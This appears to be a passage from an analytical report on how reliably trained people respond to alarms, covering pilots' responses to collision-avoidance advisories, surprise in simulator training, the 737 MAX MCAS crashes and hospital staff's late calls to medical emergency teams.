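Radar can't show why a pilot did nothing. For its 2017 study, EUROCONTROL surveyed 3,800 pilots, of whom 1,387 had received at least one advisory in the previous five years. Of the 1,321 pilots who continued with the questions, 194 (14.7%) had been in a crew that couldn't follow an advisory or didn't follow it precisely. Many pilots had received more than one advisory. Crews had not properly followed about 229 of at least 2,048 advisories, or 11%.

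The most common reason pilots gave for not following an advisory was that they could see the other aircraft and chose to avoid it by eye (59 of 131 cases, or 45%). In another 15% the advisory ended too soon for them to respond, and in 11% their aircraft was close to the ground. EUROCONTROL judged that about 38% of the failures might have been legitimate. In nearly three quarters of the rest, the reason was that the crew could see the other aircraft.

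Only two of the 131 pilots said they had failed to detect the advisory. Train drivers who pass red signals mostly fail to notice or recognise the signal, but these pilots mostly noticed and understood the advisory and decided not to follow it. A survey will overstate this difference, because pilots who never noticed an advisory can't report it. The difference still matters for training, because a louder alarm won't help when a pilot has heard the advisory and disagrees with it.

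ICAO doesn't accept seeing the other aircraft as a reason to disregard an advisory. A pilot may misjudge the other aircraft's height or be watching the wrong aircraft. In one EUROCONTROL case, the pilot of a regional jet on approach saw an ultralight aircraft, judged that it was above him and descended, although the advisory was to climb. The ultralight was actually 200 feet below him, and the two aircraft passed 200 feet apart vertically and about 130 metres apart horizontally.

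Some advisories look dangerous. A Boeing 777 crew received an order to descend through the altitude of an aircraft that was climbing towards them from below. The captain thought this would bring the two aircraft closer together, so the crew ignored the order and levelled off. The aircraft passed half a nautical mile apart horizontally and 100 to 200 feet apart vertically. TCAS sometimes chooses a crossing manoeuvre like this because it predicts that the aircraft will pass farther apart, but a pilot who has never practised one may find it hard to trust.

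Pilots' sight of the other aircraft can't explain every poor response in the radar data. In the survey, 46% of the advisories that crews hadn't followed came below 3,000 feet, where other aircraft are easier to see. In the radar study, only 27 of the 1,029 climb, descend and level-off advisories came below that height, and pilots also responded poorly to climb advisories above 29,000 feet.

### American radar and a simulator

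American researchers have also found low response rates. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) cites an earlier estimate that US pilots complied with 41% of climb advisories and 59% of descend advisories. Londner and Moss analyzed 80,955 encounters recorded around large US airports between 2008 and 2016 and found that pilots responded in only 56% of them. They counted a response if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, which was a lenient test because the advisories called for 1,500 feet per minute.

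Response rates varied widely with the circumstances. Pilots responded to 29% of the advisories that required them to reverse from a climb to a descent or vice versa, which implies a rate of about 71% for the rest. On approaches to parallel runways, the rate for these reversals was 7%. Such approaches often trigger TCAS even though both aircraft are where they should be, and obeying a climb order means abandoning the landing. US rules also let pilots disregard an advisory if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can keep safely clear, so many of the American non-responses may have broken no rule.

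Londner and Moss then simulated about four million dangerous encounters. They estimated a higher collision risk when the response rate varied with the situation than when they gave every climb or descend encounter the same average rate. Pilots tended to be less likely to respond in the riskiest encounters. An average response rate can therefore overstate how much protection a trained response provides.

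Simulator results were somewhat better. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, report that airline pilots complied fully in 68% of runs. The pilots were flying into Dallas-Fort Worth in busy simulated traffic, and Pritchett and Fleming had urged them to use their best judgment. On average, the pilots complied for 96.6% of the time that an advisory was active, so most runs without full compliance must have involved fairly brief departures from the command.

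### Why the figures disagree

| Evidence | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Michalski and Drozdowski, Method A | Required vertical speed at 8 seconds | 38% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, Method B | Adequate progress towards it at 8 seconds | 55% |
| Londner and Moss | At least 400 feet per minute the right way within 15 seconds, climbs and descents only | 56% |
| Pritchett and Fleming | Full compliance throughout a simulator run | 68% |
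| EUROCONTROL survey | Pilot doesn't recall a failure to follow | about 89% |

Much of the spread comes from how success is defined. Under Method B, pilots moved at least somewhat in the right direction in 86% of cases, counting weak responses, and in 90%, counting excessive ones too. Both figures are close to the survey's 89%, but this is partly luck, because pilots in the survey also counted some weak responses as failures. They recalled responding too weakly to only about 4% of advisories, against 31% in the radar data. Pilots who pulled up gently and heard "Clear of conflict" probably remember having followed the advisory.

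Pilots also had a reason to under-report in the survey, since many of these failures broke their company's rules. Of the 194 who admitted to a failure, 55 declined to say how many they had had. Earlier estimates varied even more widely. EUROCONTROL cites failure rates of 1% and 4% from keyword searches of incident databases and 35% from data collected in 2011. The first two figures are probably low because people seldom report an advisory that ended harmlessly.

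For a safety case, it seems fair to assume from the European data that pilots manoeuvre adequately 55% of the time, and about a third of the time for climbs and descents. Flight recorders would provide better evidence, because they capture the pilot's inputs and the exact time of the advisory. Airlines use these data to check their own crews, but according to Drozdowski and Michalski they typically don't share the results.

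These rates are far below those of British train drivers, who fail only once in 43,000. The two measures aren't equivalent, since a weak climb may still prevent a collision. Pilots in EUROCONTROL's survey usually had advance notice from a traffic advisory, both when they followed the command (80% of cases) and when they didn't (76%). But a pilot can't know from a traffic advisory whether to climb or descend, whereas a driver who sees a yellow signal knows which action is coming. Pilots also have little practice with real advisories and more reason than drivers to doubt them. Londner and Moss cite an estimate that 51% of US advisories come when the aircraft are already safely separated by 500 feet.

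### Practising without a warning

About 90% of the surveyed pilots who had followed their advisory practised the response at least once a year, compared with 84% of those who hadn't. The groups differed more in whether instructors told them in advance when a simulator session would include an advisory. Of the pilots who had followed theirs, 46% said instructors did this, compared with 59% of those who hadn't. About 15% of the pilots who got advance notice had failed to follow an advisory, compared with 10% of those who didn't get it.

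A gap of this size would arise by chance in only about one in 100 surveys, but it doesn't prove that surprise caused the better responses. Airlines that surprise their crews with advisories in training may also train them better in other ways. Experiments that compare predictable with surprising training give stronger evidence. The case for more varied practice is easier to make, because crossing manoeuvres appeared in only around 30% of pilots' training and no pilot reported having practised a reversal.

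Pritchett and Fleming found that their training programme was effective but that changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. That fits the survey, in which pilots seldom blamed the display and often overruled the advisory. FlightGlobal reports that after the first European radar results, the international pilots' and controllers' associations called the trend alarming and urged airlines to make advisories a focus of recurrent training. Better training could also help with weak responses, particularly if instructors measured the vertical speed each pilot reached and showed it to them afterwards.

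### Letting the autopilot respond

Airbus offers a function called AP/FD (autopilot/flight director) TCAS. If the autopilot is on, it flies the advisory. For a climb or descent, it starts without delay and aims for the required vertical speed plus 200 feet per minute. If the autopilot is off, the flight director shows the pilot what to fly. The crew must still watch the manoeuvre and take over if the aircraft doesn't hold the right vertical speed.

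With the autopilot function engaged, the aircraft follows the TCAS command if the pilot does nothing, instead of continuing on its old path. Developers of AI coding agents make a similar change when they replace a user's approval with an automatic classifier. The function should be most useful against late and weak responses, which make up the largest group of failures in the radar data. It helps less when a pilot sees the other aircraft and decides to overrule TCAS, because the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot.

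There is little direct evidence of how the function affects whether advisories are followed. EUROCONTROL analysed scenarios, rather than counting results, and identified the function as the only measure available to the crew that could limit the consequences once a pilot had failed to follow an advisory. In the radar study, pilots of the Airbus A320 family followed 61% of advisories under Method B, compared with 54% for the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900. Michalski and Drozdowski saw no clear difference between the two manufacturers, and they didn't separate aircraft that had the function from those that didn't. Comparing the same model with and without the function would be a much better test.

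In the simulator, an automatic response raised the share of runs with full compliance, but for crossing climbs it greatly reduced the share of time in compliance. Pritchett and Fleming's summary gives no reason for this reduction. Perhaps some pilots took back control when they saw their aircraft climbing towards the other aircraft's altitude, much as the Boeing 777 captain refused to descend. If so, pilots need to understand crossing manoeuvres even if the aircraft flies them automatically.

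Airbus has a second function, designed to prevent resolution advisories. After a traffic advisory, it reduces the aircraft's vertical speed as it nears its chosen altitude, so that TCAS no longer predicts a collision with an aircraft 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. Level-offs made up 65% of the resolution advisories in the European radar study. If such a function prevented all of these, a larger share of the remaining advisories would be real emergencies, and pilots would have better reason to obey. But a pilot who now gets an advisory every nine years would then get one less than once every 25 years, and would depend even more on simulator training.

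## Pilots meeting practised emergencies without warning

Pilots responding to a TCAS command have an instruction to follow, but in many other emergencies they first have to work out what has gone wrong. Their training may give them little practice at this. Airline pilots regularly rehearse emergencies in simulators, but regulators require fairly standardised tests, so pilots often know which emergency is coming.

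In EUROCONTROL's survey, pilots whose instructors announced TCAS advisories beforehand had failed to follow real ones somewhat more often, though a survey couldn't show why. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested the effect of surprise directly in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*. They gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots three emergencies that airline pilots practise routinely:

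- In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The pilot must lower the nose.
- In low-level wind shear, the wind changes sharply near the ground. The pilot must apply full power and climb away.
- When an engine fails on take-off, the pilot must either stop on the runway or continue and keep the aircraft straight, depending on its speed.

The pilots responded almost perfectly when these emergencies came in the form familiar from training. When the same emergencies came without warning, they took longer to respond and carried out the procedures less correctly, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*. The same pilots flew both versions, so a difference in skill between groups can't explain the result.

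Eighteen pilots are enough to reveal a large effect of surprise, but too few to show that a response is reliable. Even if all 18 handled an emergency correctly, the true failure rate could still be about 15%, because at that rate all 18 would succeed about 5% of the time (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05).

### What an announced drill leaves out

When an instructor announces that the next exercise is a stall, the pilot doesn't have to recognise it, so the drill tests only whether the pilot can carry out the recovery. More drills of this kind could make the recovery almost perfect without making the pilot any better at recognising an unexpected stall.

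Accidents show that trained pilots can fail badly at recognising an emergency. In 2009 the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 pulled back on the controls during an unexpected stall, overriding an automatic safety system, and crashed at Clarence Center, New York. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* cites the accident as an example of pilots misjudging an unexpected event despite extensive training. Pilots learn early in their careers to lower the nose in a stall, so the crew had probably learned the correct response.

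### Startle and surprise

An unexpected emergency can startle a pilot, surprise them, or both. Startle is a physical and emotional reaction to something sudden and intense that might be a threat. Within about a tenth of a second, the eyes blink, the shoulders rise and the fingers bend. If the threat continues, the heart rate rises and the body then releases stress hormones. A loud thunderclap can startle even a pilot who knew there were storms nearby. Surprise is a reaction to an event that doesn't match what a person expected, and it lasts until they find an explanation. A display that silently goes black is surprising but not very startling.

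Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) included both events in an experiment reported in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short scenarios in a moving simulator. As they flew, they listened to a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. After each scenario they rated how startled and how surprised they had been, each from 1 to 5.

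Each extra point of startle was associated with a 49-millisecond delay in responding to the numbers. Surprise had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for startle and differences between scenarios and pilots. More experienced pilots generally slowed down less.

These delays are small, since the full range from the lowest startle rating to the highest corresponds to only about 0.2 seconds. An engine failure, which the pilots had to counter by hand, slowed their responses by about 0.26 seconds compared with a normal take-off and lowered their accuracy by 25 percentage points. The pilots knew they were in no danger, so a real emergency would probably startle them more. Still, slower thinking alone seems unlikely to explain why some crews take minutes to deal with a failure, and they may instead be thinking about the wrong problem at nearly normal speed.

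### Practising failures that vary

If predictable drills leave recognition untrained, an obvious remedy is to make the drills less predictable. In 2018 researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research institute TNO tested this with 20 airline pilots in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft. Each pilot flew 14 practice runs with engine or rudder failures in about half an hour.

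During practice, the researchers told ten of the pilots before each type of failure what would go wrong and how to respond. These pilots then repeated the run with few changes. The other ten knew only that something would fail. They learned what had failed after their first attempt, and the type of failure, its timing, the side it affected and the wind kept changing.

The researchers then gave everyone a harder problem at a different airport. The right engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both failures, but not together and not through to a landing. At low speed, the pull of the good engine could overwhelm the remaining controls, so pilots had to keep their speed up or land with very little power.

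| Measure | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Power on the good engine at the critical speed | 19% | 56% |
| Time to name the engine failure correctly | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds |
| Rated surprise, from 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Rated understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.10 |

Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air, and another four landed off the runway. Three pilots in this group reacted to the loss of control by adding power, which made it worse.

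A gap as large as nine landings to two would arise by chance in fewer than one experiment in 100. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Taken alone, nine successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. The experiment also changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the pilots gained more from not knowing what would fail or from meeting more kinds of failure. The test came straight after the practice, so nobody knows how long the advantage would have lasted.

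The varied group understood and handled the failures better, but didn't identify them significantly faster. They also didn't do significantly better with an unrelated problem, a false airspeed reading, which they took an average of 118 seconds to identify, compared with 136 for the other group. Varied practice seems to have taught them how an aircraft behaves with unequal engine power, which helped in a new situation of the same kind. The experiment provides no evidence that it made them better at dealing with surprises in general.

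### A routine for the moments after a surprise

Since pilots can't practise every failure, some trainers teach a general routine for recovering from startle or surprise. *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), tested one such routine with 40 pilots from the Dutch airline KLM. The pilots learned the routine in a classroom and practised it with coaching in a simulator. Those who applied it were better at gathering information after an unexpected event, and classroom and simulator training together worked better than the classroom session alone.

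The training fitted into an ordinary airline session, but NLR concluded that pilots would need more repetition for it to stay effective, because drilled skills tend to fade. The pilots were volunteers, and KLM, which had helped to develop the routine, also supplied the system for rating their behaviour. Better information-gathering is promising, but it doesn't show that pilots respond correctly more often. A general routine also takes time, so it suits an engine problem at cruising altitude better than a TCAS command that allows five seconds to respond.

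Chen and colleagues note that EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now include startle and surprise in their rules for training pilots to prevent and recover from a loss of control.

### The response Boeing relied on in the 737 MAX

Aircraft designers also count on pilots' trained responses when they judge how dangerous a malfunction is. The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger than those on earlier 737s, and their position tended to push the nose up when the wing was already at a steep angle to the air. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

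*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the original version of MCAS worked. If the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the stabilizer. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed too steep an angle five seconds later, MCAS tilted it again.

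Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, pilots would quickly recognise the problem, because the trim wheel beside them would turn, the control column would become heavier and the nose would drop. It also assumed they would correct the movement at once and, if it continued, carry out the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. In that procedure, the pilots hold the column firmly, turn off the autopilot and automatic throttle, set two switches to CUTOUT and adjust the stabilizer by hand. On this basis, Boeing classed the malfunction as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

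Published accounts give the assumed response time as three or four seconds. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* gives three, while the US House Transportation Committee (2020), which investigated the aircraft, says federal guidelines assume four. Both figures probably refer to the same assumption, since ThePrint describes it as one second to recognise the failure and three more to react.

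Boeing had evidence that this might be too optimistic. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA. One slow response is weak evidence of how often pilots would be slow, but it was a strong reason to test more of them.

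Boeing did have pilots assess the malfunction in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the stabilizer's movement. It didn't simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off other warnings. Like an announced drill, the test made the problem much easier to recognise.

### What the crews faced

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off with a sensor on the left side reading about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and the left and right displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The crew corrected it several times before the captain set the switches to CUTOUT. When he put them back to normal, the problem returned, so he cut the system out again. The crew flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabilizer by hand. According to ThePrint, they took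 three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and halt MCAS.

The next day, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft and met the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew responded each time but only partly countered the last few pushes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

According to NDTV, both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds to respond, more than twice the assumed time. This delay can't have brought the aircraft down, because the second crew went on correcting the stabilizer's movement for several minutes. They never recognised that the repeated movements called for the runaway stabilizer procedure. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement, but this one stopped whenever they corrected it and started again five seconds later.

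On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read about 59 degrees higher than the one on the other side. The captain only partly corrected the first nose-down movement by MCAS. After the second, the crew discussed the CUTOUT switches and apparently used them. But the stabilizer was still tilted nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The switches had also disconnected the electric controls that could have corrected the tilt. About half a minute before the crash, the flight data indicate that the switches were no longer in CUTOUT. MCAS activated once more, and all 157 people on board died.

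### Would the trained procedure have been enough?

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, called the Lion Air crash a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance, the House Transportation Committee reports. This view has some support. The crew on 28 October used the procedure and landed safely, and Indonesia's investigators found that the pilots, the airline and Boeing had all contributed to the crash the next day, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. In November 2018 the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual telling pilots to use the existing procedure and leave the switches in CUTOUT for the rest of the flight.

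The procedure probably would have saved both aircraft if the crews had carried it out early and kept to it, but a designer also needs to know how often crews will do that. One of the three crews succeeded after nearly four minutes, one apparently started the procedure and then reversed part of it, and one never used it. Three flights are far too few to estimate a response rate, but none of the crews responded as quickly and correctly as Boeing had assumed.

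The pilots had also had little preparation. Before the first crash, they were largely unaware that MCAS existed, and Boeing had aimed to design the plane so that pilots moving from the previous 737 would need no simulator training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots couldn't fly the two models interchangeably. Indonesia's investigators, quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019), said the lack of guidance on MCAS made it harder for crews to respond properly. They also said Boeing's assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines, which suggests that other manufacturers could have made the same mistake.

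### What US investigators recommended in 2019

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, considering every alert that might accompany a failure and how those alerts would affect the pilots' response. Where pilots might not respond as assumed, Boeing should change the design, the procedures or the training. The NTSB also asked the FAA to require the same for other US-certified airliners and to notify foreign regulators.

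It also called for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for the FAA to build those methods into its certification rules. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. The last two recommendations were that the FAA set design standards for diagnostic tools that show crews which action is most urgent when several alerts come at once, and then require those tools on airliners.

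In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all 737 MAX pilots. To prepare pilots for what the Lion Air crews faced, instructors would need to simulate the faulty sensor with all its warnings, without saying beforehand that the exercise was about MCAS.

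## Hospital staff calling the emergency team and starting resuscitation

Ward nurses often have far more time to respond than pilots do. A patient's breathing, pulse or blood pressure commonly becomes abnormal hours before the heart stops. Many hospitals therefore have a medical emergency team, a small group of intensive care staff who come to the ward while the patient can still recover. Other hospitals use names such as rapid response team or critical care outreach. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019), a systematic review of 31 studies, traces the idea to Liverpool Hospital in Sydney, which set up the first such team in 1989. Ward staff usually call the team by phone, which takes no special skill.

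### The calling criteria

A short written list tells staff when to call. Jones, Bates and colleagues (2005), in *Circadian pattern of activation of the medical emergency team*, give the one used at the Austin Hospital in Melbourne:

| Sign | Call the team if |
|---|---|
| Heart rate | below 40 or above 130 beats a minute |
| Systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) | below 90 mmHg |
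| Breathing rate | below 8 or above 30 breaths a minute |
| Oxygen saturation of the blood | below 90% even though the patient is getting oxygen |
| Urine output | below 50 ml in four hours |
| Consciousness | it changes suddenly |
| Staff concern | a member of staff is worried |

Any one of these criteria is enough to call the emergency team, as Sundararajan, Flabouris and Thompson (2016) explain in *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems*. For example, a patient with a heart rate of 135 and otherwise normal signs qualifies. Marshall, Kitto and colleagues (2011) point out in *Why don't hospital staff activate the rapid response system (RRS)* that such a list lets a nurse ask for help without first diagnosing the problem.

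The last line of the table, worry, isn't a fixed trigger, because it relies on judgment. Staff can call because they are worried even if the patient's numbers look normal, but they should still call about abnormal numbers when they aren't worried. Difonzo cites a study of six hospitals in which worry was the most common reason for a call, accounting for 29% of 3,194 calls.

### How often the call comes late or not at all

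The best-known test of medical emergency teams is the MERIT trial, which randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006) reports that staff at the 12 hospitals spent four months learning the criteria for calling the team from lectures, videos and booklets. The criteria were also attached to their ID badges and displayed on posters, and staff got regular reminders. During the six-month study period that followed, each hospital was responsible for keeping staff aware of the system.

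The training greatly increased the number of calls. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with the new team and 3.1 in the others. Even so, staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care. Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions together came to 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the team and 5.86 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chrysochoou and Gunn think the trial was probably too small to detect a benefit, because the investigators estimated that it would have needed more than 100 hospitals. They also mention the missed calls as a possible reason it found no clear benefit.

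The 30% leaves out patients whom the team reached early and treated successfully on the ward, so it isn't a response rate for all patients who met the criteria. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, notes that nobody knows how many MERIT patients met the criteria and then had no serious event. It adds that about 90% of those who met the criteria were referred to intensive care staff, with or without the new team. So when nobody called the team, help often still came by another route, though perhaps later.

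Most other studies start from the calls that staff made and look back for earlier warning signs, so they miss the worst failures, in which staff never called. Suppose 100 patients meet the criteria, and staff call on time for 45, late for 15 and never for 40. A study of the 60 calls would find that 25% were late, but staff failed to call on time for 55% of the patients.

*Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) examined 285 calls at a Portuguese hospital. In 63 of them (22.1%), records showed that the patient had met the criteria for calling the team more than 15 minutes before the call. The researchers excluded another 116 calls because the forms were incomplete. Of the 222 calls counted as timely, 65 were for a cardiac arrest. In some of those cases there may have been no earlier warning, but in others perhaps nobody had checked for one.

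In *Physiological antecedents and ward clinician responses before medical emergency team activation*, Sprogis, Currey and colleagues (2017) audited the records of 200 patients whom the emergency team had seen at an Australian hospital. The hospital also had milder thresholds that call for an urgent clinical review before the emergency team is needed. In the 24 hours before the team's visit, 157 patients (78.5%) had crossed one of these, typically for the first time about 17 hours before the call. According to Difonzo, the records showed no nursing action after the first crossing in 91 of the 157 cases. Nurses may have acted without recording it, and these patients had not necessarily met the criteria for calling the emergency team.

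Across nine studies in Difonzo's review, the share of late or missed calls ranged from 21.4% to 57%. The studies set different limits for a late call, from 15 minutes to 24 hours, but this alone doesn't explain the range. The 57% comes from a US hospital that allowed an hour from the first abnormal sign. An analysis of 3,135 calls from the MERIT hospitals used a shorter limit, 15 minutes from the first recorded calling criterion, yet found 30% late.

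Researchers have to check patients' records to find the emergency calls that staff should have made but didn't. For *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols* (2012), Shearer, Marshall and colleagues checked the charts of all 570 adult ward patients in four Melbourne hospitals on one day in 2009. In the previous 24 hours, 23 patients had met the criteria for calling the emergency team, and staff had not called it for ten of them (43%). With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly two thirds.

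The same hospitals' call logs suggest the rate may have been worse than 43%. Over the following weeks, the hospitals recorded 9.7 team calls per 1,000 patient days, while the one-day check had found about 40 patients per 1,000 who met the criteria. If that day was typical, staff made about one call for every four patients who qualified each day. Some patients probably met the criteria for several days and needed only one call, which would explain part of the gap.

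| Study | Whom it counted | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERIT study investigators | Patients who met the criteria and later entered intensive care | No team call | 70% |
| Shearer and colleagues | All ward patients who met the criteria within 24 hours | No team call | 43% |
| Barbosa and colleagues | Calls that staff made | Criteria met more than 15 minutes earlier | 22% |
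| Sprogis and colleagues | Patients who crossed a milder threshold before a team call | No nursing action on record | 58% |

Late calls are associated with worse outcomes. In a Brazilian hospital in Difonzo's review, 62% of patients with a late call died within 30days, compared with 42% of the others. Delay may not have caused all of that difference, because staff sometimes hold off calling when a patient is already dying and has agreed to limits on treatment. In the MERIT hospitals, however, late calls were still associated with 1.8 times the odds of death after statistical adjustment.

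### Signs that nobody measured or wrote down

Hospital staff can notice a trigger such as a breathing rate of 32 only after somebody counts the patient's breaths, whereas a train driver can see a red signal by looking ahead.

At the Austin Hospital, nurses made routine observations every four hours. Jones and colleagues sorted 2,568 calls to the emergency team by time of day. Calls were more frequent in the half hour after these observations and in the half hour before each nursing handover. The busiest half hour, from 8:00 to 8:30 in the evening, had nearly 1.8 times the average number. Deterioration is unlikely to follow the nurses' schedule, so many patients had probably been getting worse for some time before anyone noticed.

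Staff neglect breathing rate in particular. In one Australian hospital that Difonzo cites, nurses recorded it about once a day but recorded blood pressure five times a day. Danish nurses said that at night and during busy periods they regularly checked patients less often than the rules required. Other nurses described the checks as time-consuming and unnecessary for patients who seemed stable.

Even when staff measure a patient's signs, they may not get a usable warning. In another study in the review, 142 of 178 patients had at least one abnormal sign, but the nurses had documented the abnormality for only 28 of them. Some hospitals use an early warning score, in which each abnormal sign adds points and the total determines the response. Staff on one British ward got the score wrong for 19% of patients and made more mistakes when the score was high.

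### Why staff who recognised the trigger didn't call

Lack of knowledge explains only a minority of missed calls. Shearer and colleagues interviewed 91 nurses and doctors involved in cases where staff should have called the emergency team but didn't. Of these, 69% had recognised that the patient met the criteria, and 76% had been quite or very concerned. Asked why nobody called, 54% said they had felt the situation was under control on the ward, and another 30% said that intensive care staff were already involved but had no free bed. Only one person felt too junior to call.

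These people knew that the patient had gone on to have a cardiac arrest, die or enter intensive care, so some may have been defending themselves. But ward staff have good reason to think that most patients who meet the criteria will be fine. Of the 23 patients in the one-day check, only one had a serious adverse event. A nurse who calls for every such patient might see about 22 calls that seem unnecessary for each one that clearly matters. The hospital can still reasonably want all 23 calls, because a patient may die if the team isn't called when needed, while an unneeded visit only takes some of the team's time. During the check, the researchers themselves called the team for one of the ten patients for whom staff had not, and that patient had emergency surgery the same day.

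The nurses reason like pilots who ignore a collision-avoidance command because they can see the other aircraft. Both groups treat a rule that was meant to replace their judgment as one more piece of information.

Fear of rebuke adds to the reluctance. About 27% of Shearer's interviewees expected a negative or hostile reaction from medical colleagues if they called, and 13% expected one from nursing colleagues. *Hospital System Barriers to Rapid Response Team Activation* (2015) found, from interviews with 12 nurses, that the need to justify the call held them back most. *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* (Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues, 2025) explored the same worry with six nurses in Ontario. These two interview studies are too small to show how common the fear is, but in a survey of 275 Canadian nurses included in Difonzo's review, 15% were reluctant to call because they feared criticism. Written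 criteria should remove this problem, since a heart rate of 135 is then enough to justify a call, but only if the team that arrives accepts that. Staff at an AI company deciding whether to escalate a warning about a model may likewise need their managers to accept that meeting the criteria is reason enough.

Many nurses also turn to the patient's own doctor first. In the Canadian survey, 76% said they would do so before calling the team, and 72% of nurses gave a similar answer in an Australian hospital where the team had existed for four years. This older custom competes with the written rule. But nurses' deference can't be the whole explanation for late calls, because doctors are often slower to call. In the Brazilian hospital, 29% of doctors' calls were late, compared with 18% of nurses'. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that some doctors feel a call implies they can't manage their own patient.

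More of the usual training may not change this much. In an Italian survey of 1,812 nurses and doctors, those who had taken a course on the emergency team generally reported fewer barriers, but they were just as reluctant as the others to call for a patient who met the criteria. Experience with a team seems to help more. One Australian hospital cut the share of late calls from 40% to 22% over five years. The Portuguese hospital had run its team since 1998 and widened its criteria in 2002, but 22% of its calls were still late more than a decade later.

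### Automatic alerts and compulsory calls

If nurses take too few measurements and hesitate to call, a hospital can automate both tasks. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients*, a 2024 paper, argues that the usual arrangement has a single weak point because it depends on the person at the bedside to raise the alarm. An automated system can notify senior staff elsewhere in the hospital at the same time. This adds the kind of redundancy that engineers build into industrial plants, and nurses no longer have to justify the call. However, a cost model doesn't show how often staff would respond to such alerts.

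The clearest figures, which are older and less encouraging, come from a Finnish hospital that Difonzo describes. Staff there had vital signs on record for 96% of patients on automatic monitors and 74% of the rest. For breathing rate, the figures were 75% and 17%. Yet failures to call the emergency team in time were more common with the monitors, at 81% against 53%. Part of this gap may exist because a hospital can only record a failure to act on a sign that was measured. The patients on monitors may also have been sicker. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that better detection alone will fix the problem.

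Continuous monitoring also produces false alarms. Barbosa and colleagues cite a study in which 40.6% of the abnormalities detected by continuous monitoring were artefacts, which a loose sensor might cause, for example. Alerts sent straight to the emergency team would bring the team to many patients with false readings unless someone checked the readings first, which would restore the human step the alerts were supposed to remove.

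Making parts of the response compulsory has had better results. In a Dutch hospital, some wards had to measure vital signs and calculate the warning score three times a day, while others did so when staff thought it necessary. Nurses calculated the score for 70% of measurements on the first group of wards and 2% on the others, and the first group made twice as many calls to the emergency team per admission. *Emergency critical care*, a 2024 review, reports that the best results came from mature, dedicated teams in hospitals where calling was mandatory. Such hospitals differ from others in many ways, so the maturity of the teams may explain the results as much as the rule does. Most ordinary calling criteria are already worded as requirements, and their effect probably depends on whether anyone follows up when staff ignore them.

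Making calls compulsory also requires a team that is free to respond. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system* reports that at a Nigerian teaching hospital, nobody from the team came to 11 of 95 calls because the members were busy with other patients. When someone did come, they took 13 minutes on average to arrive.

### How quickly resuscitation skills fade

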